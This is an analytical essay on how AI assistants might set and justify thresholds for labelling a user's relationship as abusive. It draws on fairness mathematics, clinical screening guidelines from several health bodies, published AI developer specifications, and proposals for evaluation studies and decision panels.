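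| | 300 abused, standard rule | 100 abused, standard rule | 100 abused, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused people found | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Others falsely labelled | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Share of labels that are correct | 77% | 47% | 77% |

The standard rule is equally likely to detect abused people in both groups, and equally likely to falsely accuse innocent partners. But a label is correct 77% of the time in one group and 47% in the other. A stricter rule for the second group makes labels equally likely to be correct in both, but it misses half of the abused people in the second group.

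Chouldechova's equation gives the general rule. If p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the test produces no false positives.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tests that give probabilities. Applied to abuse, its three conditions are that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of abuse in both groups, that the average score for abused people is the same in both groups, and that the average score for people who were not abused is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the test is perfect or the base rates are equal.

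The conflict may be mild in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can nearly equalise all these measures when base rates differ moderately, if people accept a small difference between groups. With HARK's published accuracy and the invented base rates of 15% and 10%, equal error rates would give predictive values of 74% and 64%. Whether a ten-point gap is tolerable depends on how the system responds. If it offers a hotline number, it matters more that abused men and women are equally likely to receive it. But if it calls a partner an abuser, that partner has a strong interest in the label being equally trustworthy for both groups.

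### Same-sex couples

Less is known about screening accuracy for same-sex couples. Feltner and colleagues call for studies of how well screening works for them and for transgender people. Researchers have developed some questionnaires for transgender people, but their review found no eligible study that had tested these questionnaires in a new group.

Llama reported technology-facilitated abuse in about 5% of stories when the couple was two women or two men, but in under 2% when the same stories were about a man and a woman. Without expert labels, nobody can say whether the higher rate reflects more false labels or more correct ones. Only 45 of the 475 original posts came from same-sex couples, so most of the same-sex versions were adapted from stories about a man and a woman. Those stories would rarely include a threat to tell a partner's family that he is gay, which can be a powerful means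 of control. An assistant can use the same threshold for same-sex couples, but it needs to ask about threats like this one.

### Language and culture

Models' answers also vary by language, as they did in the apology-letter audit, and language can change how much gender matters. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models prioritized emergency calls. When someone reported being followed home, the models gave the call higher priority if the victim was female, and the gap was 1.4 times as large in Mandarin as in English. A developer who checks for gender bias only in English may underestimate it in other languages.

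Differences in norms are harder to deal with. Chang and colleagues cite an Indian national survey in which 44% of men considered wife-beating justified in at least one situation, and research finding that people recognise non-physical abuse less readily in Chinese contexts than in British ones. An assistant that adopted such norms could call a beating ordinary and not count that answer as an error, even though the woman would be just as badly hurt.

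Custom can still change what an act is evidence of. Where nearly every couple shares phone passcodes, a shared passcode is almost no evidence of control. A husband's parents may help manage the household's money without anyone meaning to trap his wife. An assistant that treated these arrangements as warning signs would falsely label many families whose customs it didn't understand. It can give such details less weight while keeping the same standard for what counts as abuse. It would learn more by asking what happens if the wife changes her passcode or wants money of her own. If she would be punished for either, the arrangement is controlling, even if her neighbours live the same way.

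This won't satisfy someone who thinks a person's freedom to refuse matters less than family duty. They disagree about what abuse is, and adjusting the base rate or the threshold won't settle that. An assistant can at least tell the woman which standard it is using, so that she can reject the standard without having to dispute the facts.

Developers can, however, fix poor accuracy in her language, which may matter most to women with few other sources of help. Chang and colleagues cite Australian services for migrant and refugee women, which report that qualified interpreters are often not used. When an abusive partner interprets instead, he can control what a doctor or police officer hears. An assistant that understands her language could let her describe the relationship without him, provided he doesn't read her phone.

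## Who should set the thresholds, and on what evidence

Health bodies have long had to decide whether doctors and nurses should ask women about partner violence, and they have given different advice after reading much the same studies. They disagree about what counts as a benefit, what to do when evidence is limited, and what help women will get afterwards. Anyone who sets thresholds for an AI assistant has to settle these questions too, and AI companies now do so largely by themselves.

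### Similar evidence, different advice

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force gives a grade B to screening women of reproductive age for partner abuse, meaning it is moderately certain of a moderate net benefit. The screening trials found no such benefit, so the Task Force relied on evidence that questionnaires can identify abused women and that some long support programmes for pregnant women and new mothers reduced violence. No trial compared screening followed by such a programme with no screening. For other women, the recommendation rests on the assumption that similar support would work and that they could get it.

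The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers and the National Health Service, does not recommend screening for partner violence. UK NSC's *Partner violence* cites a lack of evidence that screening would reduce violence or improve health. UK NSC's *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (2025), an evidence map published in May 2026, considered 234 papers and included ten, one of which was the review that Feltner and colleagues wrote for the American Task Force.

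The British researchers wanted evidence about screening programmes as a whole. Their primary outcomes were less violence, prevention of violence, and harm caused by screening, but eight of the ten papers reported none of these. Most measured how many abused women the staff found or referred, which was a secondary outcome for the researchers. They advised the committee to archive the topic, and it has.

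England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) takes a third position, that trained staff in certain services, including antenatal care, sexual health and mental health, should ask about abuse routinely, even when they see no sign of it. They should ask in private and have a formal way to refer people for help. NICE's quality standard also values helping a person know that she is not alone and feel that she will be believed, which a conversation can do even if the violence continues. Wales goes further and makes routine enquiry a government requirement, according to Aneurin Bevan University Health Board's *Routine Enquiry into Domestic Abuse in the Perinatal Period* (2026).

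The World Health Organization's *Responding to Intimate Partner Violence and Sexual Violence Against Women* (2013) advises against asking women about violence at every health-care visit. It recommends asking when a woman has a condition that abuse may cause or complicate, such as depression. Part of its reasoning was that in clinics where violence is common and referral options are few, asking everyone takes time away from women who have already disclosed abuse and can become a box-ticking exercise. A minority of the guideline group disagreed, arguing that nobody can help a woman whose abuse goes undetected, and that staff who choose whom to ask may rely on stereotypes.

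| Body | Advice | Main reason | Help it expects to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Task Force | Screen women of reproductive age | Questionnaires find abuse, and some long programmes reduce it | Ongoing support with several components |
| UK NSC | No screening programme | No proof that screening reduces violence or improves health | Evidence on available help is too weak |
| NICE | Ask routinely in certain services | Asking helps people to disclose abuse and get support | Formal referral |
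| WHO | Ask when there are clinical signs; routine asking is possible in antenatal care | No proven benefit from asking everyone, and staff time is scarce | Immediate basic support, then referral |

The two British positions are compatible, because a national screening programme is a much larger commitment than asking questions in a maternity clinic. UK NSC's *Screening for intimate partner violence* (2026) includes comments from people who draw this distinction. Susan Bewley, an emeritus professor of obstetrics, objected that partner violence is not a condition with a "treatment" that doctors can apply, but praised routine enquiry as a way to build trust. Ceryl Teleri Davies, a research fellow, thought the lack of evidence for screening the whole population should not rule out targeted screening in services such as antenatal care.

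The disagreement is mostly about people who have shown no sign of abuse. In USPSTF's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Issues Final Recommendation Statement* (2025), Task Force member Tumaini Coker encouraged clinicians to evaluate anyone who expresses concerns. WHO wants immediate support for any woman who discloses violence. The woman whose boyfriend checks her phone has at least expressed a concern, so these bodies give an assistant little reason to avoid the subject with her. They would disagree more about a user who has only asked for help choosing a restaurant for her anniversary.

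A screening committee can also decline to start a programme until somebody proves that it works, but an assistant must reply somehow once a woman asks it for advice. Nobody has proved that a reply which ignores possible abuse is safe, so the burden of proof can't fall only on those who want the assistant to raise the subject.

WHO's minimum requirements for asking about abuse are harder for an assistant to meet. They are a protocol, training, a private setting, confidentiality and a system for referral. A developer can write the protocol, train the model and supply hotline numbers, but can't guarantee a private setting or confidentiality.

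### What developers have written down

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should instead help the user think it through. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, included a similar case, in which a user was no longer sure she liked a man and asked whether to break up with him (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the model left the decision to her and asked when her feelings had begun to change, while in the forbidden one it told her that merely asking the question showed the relationship was over.

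This is good guidance for a user whose affection has faded, but it doesn't show what the assistant should do if her partner has threatened her. In that case, asking her to reflect on her feelings would be a poor substitute for telling her about the danger. The same version told the assistant to avoid judgement in conversations about mental health, but also to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". With the phone-checking boyfriend, the assistant can avoid judging the woman, but it has to judge his conduct to some extent to know whether it is normalising harm.

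OpenAI has since revised the rules. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a woman's assumption that she was wrong to refuse to share her location, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, who here include the boyfriend even though he is not the user.

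These values are sensible but don't set a threshold. An assistant could use them to justify calling him controlling, because that helps her understand her situation, or holding back, because she should reach her own conclusion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version was similar in practice to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

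The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, then choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. This is close to reasoning from base rates and the unequal harms of different errors, though the model must estimate both. Under the constitution, Claude should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude has instructed. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app, at least in 2025, mostly listed kinds of harmful output to avoid.

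None of the three companies seems to have published how likely abuse must be before its assistant should call a relationship abusive. Training sets that threshold instead, as people or other AI models compare possible replies and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they consistently prefer replies that identify controlling behavior, the assistant's threshold falls without anyone having written down a lower one. A rater who has two minutes for each comparison may influence the reply more than the published values do.

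Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to compare 16 models with the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found significant and consistent discrepancies. The audit mainly used each company's own model to judge whether its models followed its rules, so a company can't easily blame the result on a rival's interpretation. Those models are now old, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models still don't fully match the company's rules, partly because training can't cover every situation.

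### Who else could decide

Developers can see how people use their assistants, compare several replies and correct a mistake within weeks. They are also the only candidates who can put a decision into effect. OpenAI lets anyone in the company propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version. But they all work for a company that benefits when users return, and users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to an assistant that agreed with them. A company may also fear a lawsuit over one missed case of abuse more than thousands of unnecessary break-ups that nobody traces back to it. These pressures could move a threshold in either direction without anyone intending it.

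Clinicians know how to ask about frightening things and what tends to happen next. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and replies that fell short of the company's standards became 65–80% less common. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* reports that the company also showed its rules for teenagers to the American Psychological Association before publishing them.

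This success wouldn't necessarily carry over to partner abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* covers three areas, which are mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. An excellent psychiatrist may never have helped a woman plan her escape from a man who tracks her phone. Clinicians' experience also comes from patients, and many people who ask an assistant about a boyfriend would never take the question to a clinic. Medical experts can disagree too, as the divergent screening recommendations show.

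Survivor organisations have the most direct knowledge of the harm done when abuse is missed. They would notice, for example, that a seemingly sensible suggestion to change a password could provoke an attack. They also meet the women whom clinics and police have failed. But they rarely meet couples who separated because of a false label, and it isn't their job to represent an accused boyfriend. They are therefore essential for judging whether a reply is safe, but less suited to deciding alone how many false labels are acceptable.

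Inviting survivors and the charities that support them to comment isn't enough to involve them. The UK NSC emailed 23 organisations about its recommendation, including Refuge, SafeLives and Women's Aid. It received four responses, none from those three charities, which may have agreed with the recommendation or lacked the staff to reply. WHO is giving survivors a larger role as it updates its 2013 guideline. *Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women* (2026) says the group reviewing the evidence includes survivors, alongside researchers, advocates and clinicians. WHO is also collecting survivors' views through an anonymous questionnaire that takes about five minutes.

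Regulators can bind every company at once and can protect the boyfriend, who never agreed to any assistant's terms of service. Existing law mostly addresses other problems. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires governments to provide specialist support and free helplines. It also sets a standard of evidence for breaking confidentiality. Health professionals must be free to report to the authorities when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm. These duties fall on member states rather than chatbot makers, and the states have until June 2027 to bring their laws into line.

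The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes software that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, which should cover a system like VioGén. It does not include ordinary relationship advice from a general-purpose assistant. The Act also bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but openly giving bad advice is not necessarily manipulation. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy on its own since August 2025. Neither state law sets a minimum level of confidence for a chatbot to call someone's partner abusive.

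A law probably shouldn't fix the threshold, because it could quickly become outdated. WHO is only now updating its advice from 2013, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. Fining companies only for missed abuse would also encourage false labels. A regulator could instead require each company to measure both errors, publish the results and explain the threshold it chose. Companies could still choose bad thresholds, but outsiders would be able to spot them.

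The remaining candidate to set the thresholds is the woman herself, who knows what the relationship means to her. Some women may want a blunt opinion and others help with thinking it through. OpenAI lets users change many of its default rules, but in October 2025 it placed the break-up example under a rule they could not change.

Leaving the threshold to her has two problems. Her boyfriend would bear some of the risk she accepted, and a woman under his control might choose the setting he would want. If he uses her phone, he could change it himself. A switch labelled "don't comment on my relationship" would be most dangerous for the people who most needed the comment. She could safely choose how blunt or detailed the assistant should be, as long as no setting stopped it from warning her after she said he had choked her.

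### Separating facts from values

Setting a threshold requires facts about what a reply causes and a judgement about how much each result matters. Different people are competent to settle each part, and much of the argument over who should decide comes from treating the two as a single judgement.

Suppose researchers studied what happened after an assistant called relationships abusive. For every 1,000 abused women who heard this, 60 got help they would otherwise have missed. For every 1,000 women who heard it but were not being abused, 20 separated from their partners because of the label. If one needless separation is as bad as one missed chance of help, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the facts and the values. All the numbers are invented.

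| Needless separations per 1,000 false labels | A separation is half as bad as missed help | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 60 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Research could show which row is closest to the truth. Developers have records of the conversations, survivor organisations know how to contact women safely, and clinicians can judge whether the help was useful. None of this expertise qualifies them to say which column is right. A doctor may know far more about injuries than the woman does, but has no special knowledge of how much a relationship is worth. OpenAI makes a similar point about its models: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

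People who might have to live with either error should choose the column. A panel could include survivors, people whose partners had wrongly come to see them as abusers, and members of the public with no personal stake. Its members could answer concrete questions, such as how many needless separations they would accept for one woman to get help sooner. A pilot in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and rules proposed by OpenAI offers some precedent. However, reviewing a company's draft gives people less influence than setting this ratio before the company writes its draft.

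Facts can't be fully separated from value judgements. UK NSC's researchers made a value judgement when they listed reduced violence as a primary outcome and finding abused women as a secondary one. A separation after a false label is also hard to classify as a harm or a benefit if the man was harmless but the woman is glad she left. The panel should therefore help choose the outcomes before researchers measure them. Otherwise, the researchers will make some of these value judgements without noticing.

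Its members will probably still disagree. If half of them favour a threshold of 8% and half favour 25%, an average of about 17% would satisfy neither group. When the disagreement changes the reply, as it would for a woman who has a 15% chance of being in an abusive relationship, the developer should publish the split and say which side it took.

### What adequate evidence would include

A fair test needs matched cases in which the same behaviour is abusive in one and harmless in another. The message about phone-checking could have three versions. In the first, the woman adds that her boyfriend hid her keys the day after she last went out. In the second, she says he grumbled and then asked whether she had enjoyed herself. In the third, she adds nothing. An assistant that replies to the first two in the same way is reacting to the mention of a phone and ignoring the evidence of control. The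 right reply to the third may well be a question, which a test that accepts only "abusive" or "not abusive" would penalise.

Researchers should then report how often the assistant asked about fear, gave a hotline number, described the behaviour as controlling, called the relationship abusive or urged the woman to leave, with separate rates for abusive and harmless cases. This would show both errors for each type of response, which a single accuracy figure would not. To estimate a false-label rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, researchers would need roughly 460 harmless cases. OpenAI has released tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, but the tests use a small number of examples to cover as many rules as possible, so they can't provide this precision for one subject.

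Chang and colleagues want developers to test, before release, whether a model protects women equally well in different languages. They also want auditors to report separately how often a model refuses to write the apology letter, what its letters commit the woman to, and how well it recognises her situation. Their audit lacked harmless requests, but they have published their messages, coding manual and scoring tool, so another team could fairly easily write a harmless counterpart to each message and rerun the audit.

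Both specialists and survivors should label the cases, without seeing each other's answers. Researchers should publish the disagreements instead of replacing them with a majority verdict. If seven of ten people call a case abusive, an assistant that says "this could be control" describes it better than one that is certain either way. Even specialists often disagree about such conversations. The mental health clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

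The test should last several turns, because the most important fact may come out only if the assistant asks for it. A researcher could write a hidden history for each woman, including whether she is afraid and who reads her messages, and have an actor or another AI model play her and reveal it only in answer to a relevant question. She should sometimes object that her partner isn't like that, to see whether the assistant drops a justified concern. AI models are a cheap way to play the part, but they may answer more openly than a frightened woman would, so researchers should compare some of their conversations with ones that survivors helped script.

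Finally, someone has to find out what users do after reading the reply. Screening researchers have already written suitable questions. In the Canadian trial, women said whether their home life had become less or more difficult because staff had asked them about partner violence. In a trial of brief counselling, researchers asked each woman whose abusive partner knew about the study whether the partner had become angry or restricted her freedom. Researchers could ask an assistant's users similar questions a month later, and also ask whether they had sought help, separated or shown the reply to anyone. Users would need to agree to this in advance and choose a contact method their partners couldn't see.

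Parts of this evidence already exist, but no study seems to combine them.

| What is needed | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched abusive and harmless cases | The apology-letter audit used only abusive cases, and the grooming study only chats that were not grooming | One set with both, about partners |
| Both errors | Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 500 abusive posts and 80 others | Current models and many more harmless cases |
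| Labels from specialists and survivors | Specialists and survivors separately rated replies about technology-facilitated abuse | Both groups labelling the same relationships, with disagreements published |
| Several turns | Cheng and colleagues studied eight-turn chats about low-stakes conflicts | Conversations about possible abuse |
| Follow-up of users | Trials of screening and counselling | The same for people who asked an assistant |

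Developers don't need all of this evidence before changing anything. WHO recommended leaflets about partner violence in places such as women's washrooms despite finding no relevant evidence, presumably because a leaflet costs little and a woman can ignore it. A developer can have an assistant ask about fear for similar reasons, if the developer also takes care over who might read the answer. Before letting the assistant call relationships abusive, the developer should know how often the label is wrong. Having the assistant alert the police without the user's consent should first require follow-up evidence that this makes women safer, which nobody has.
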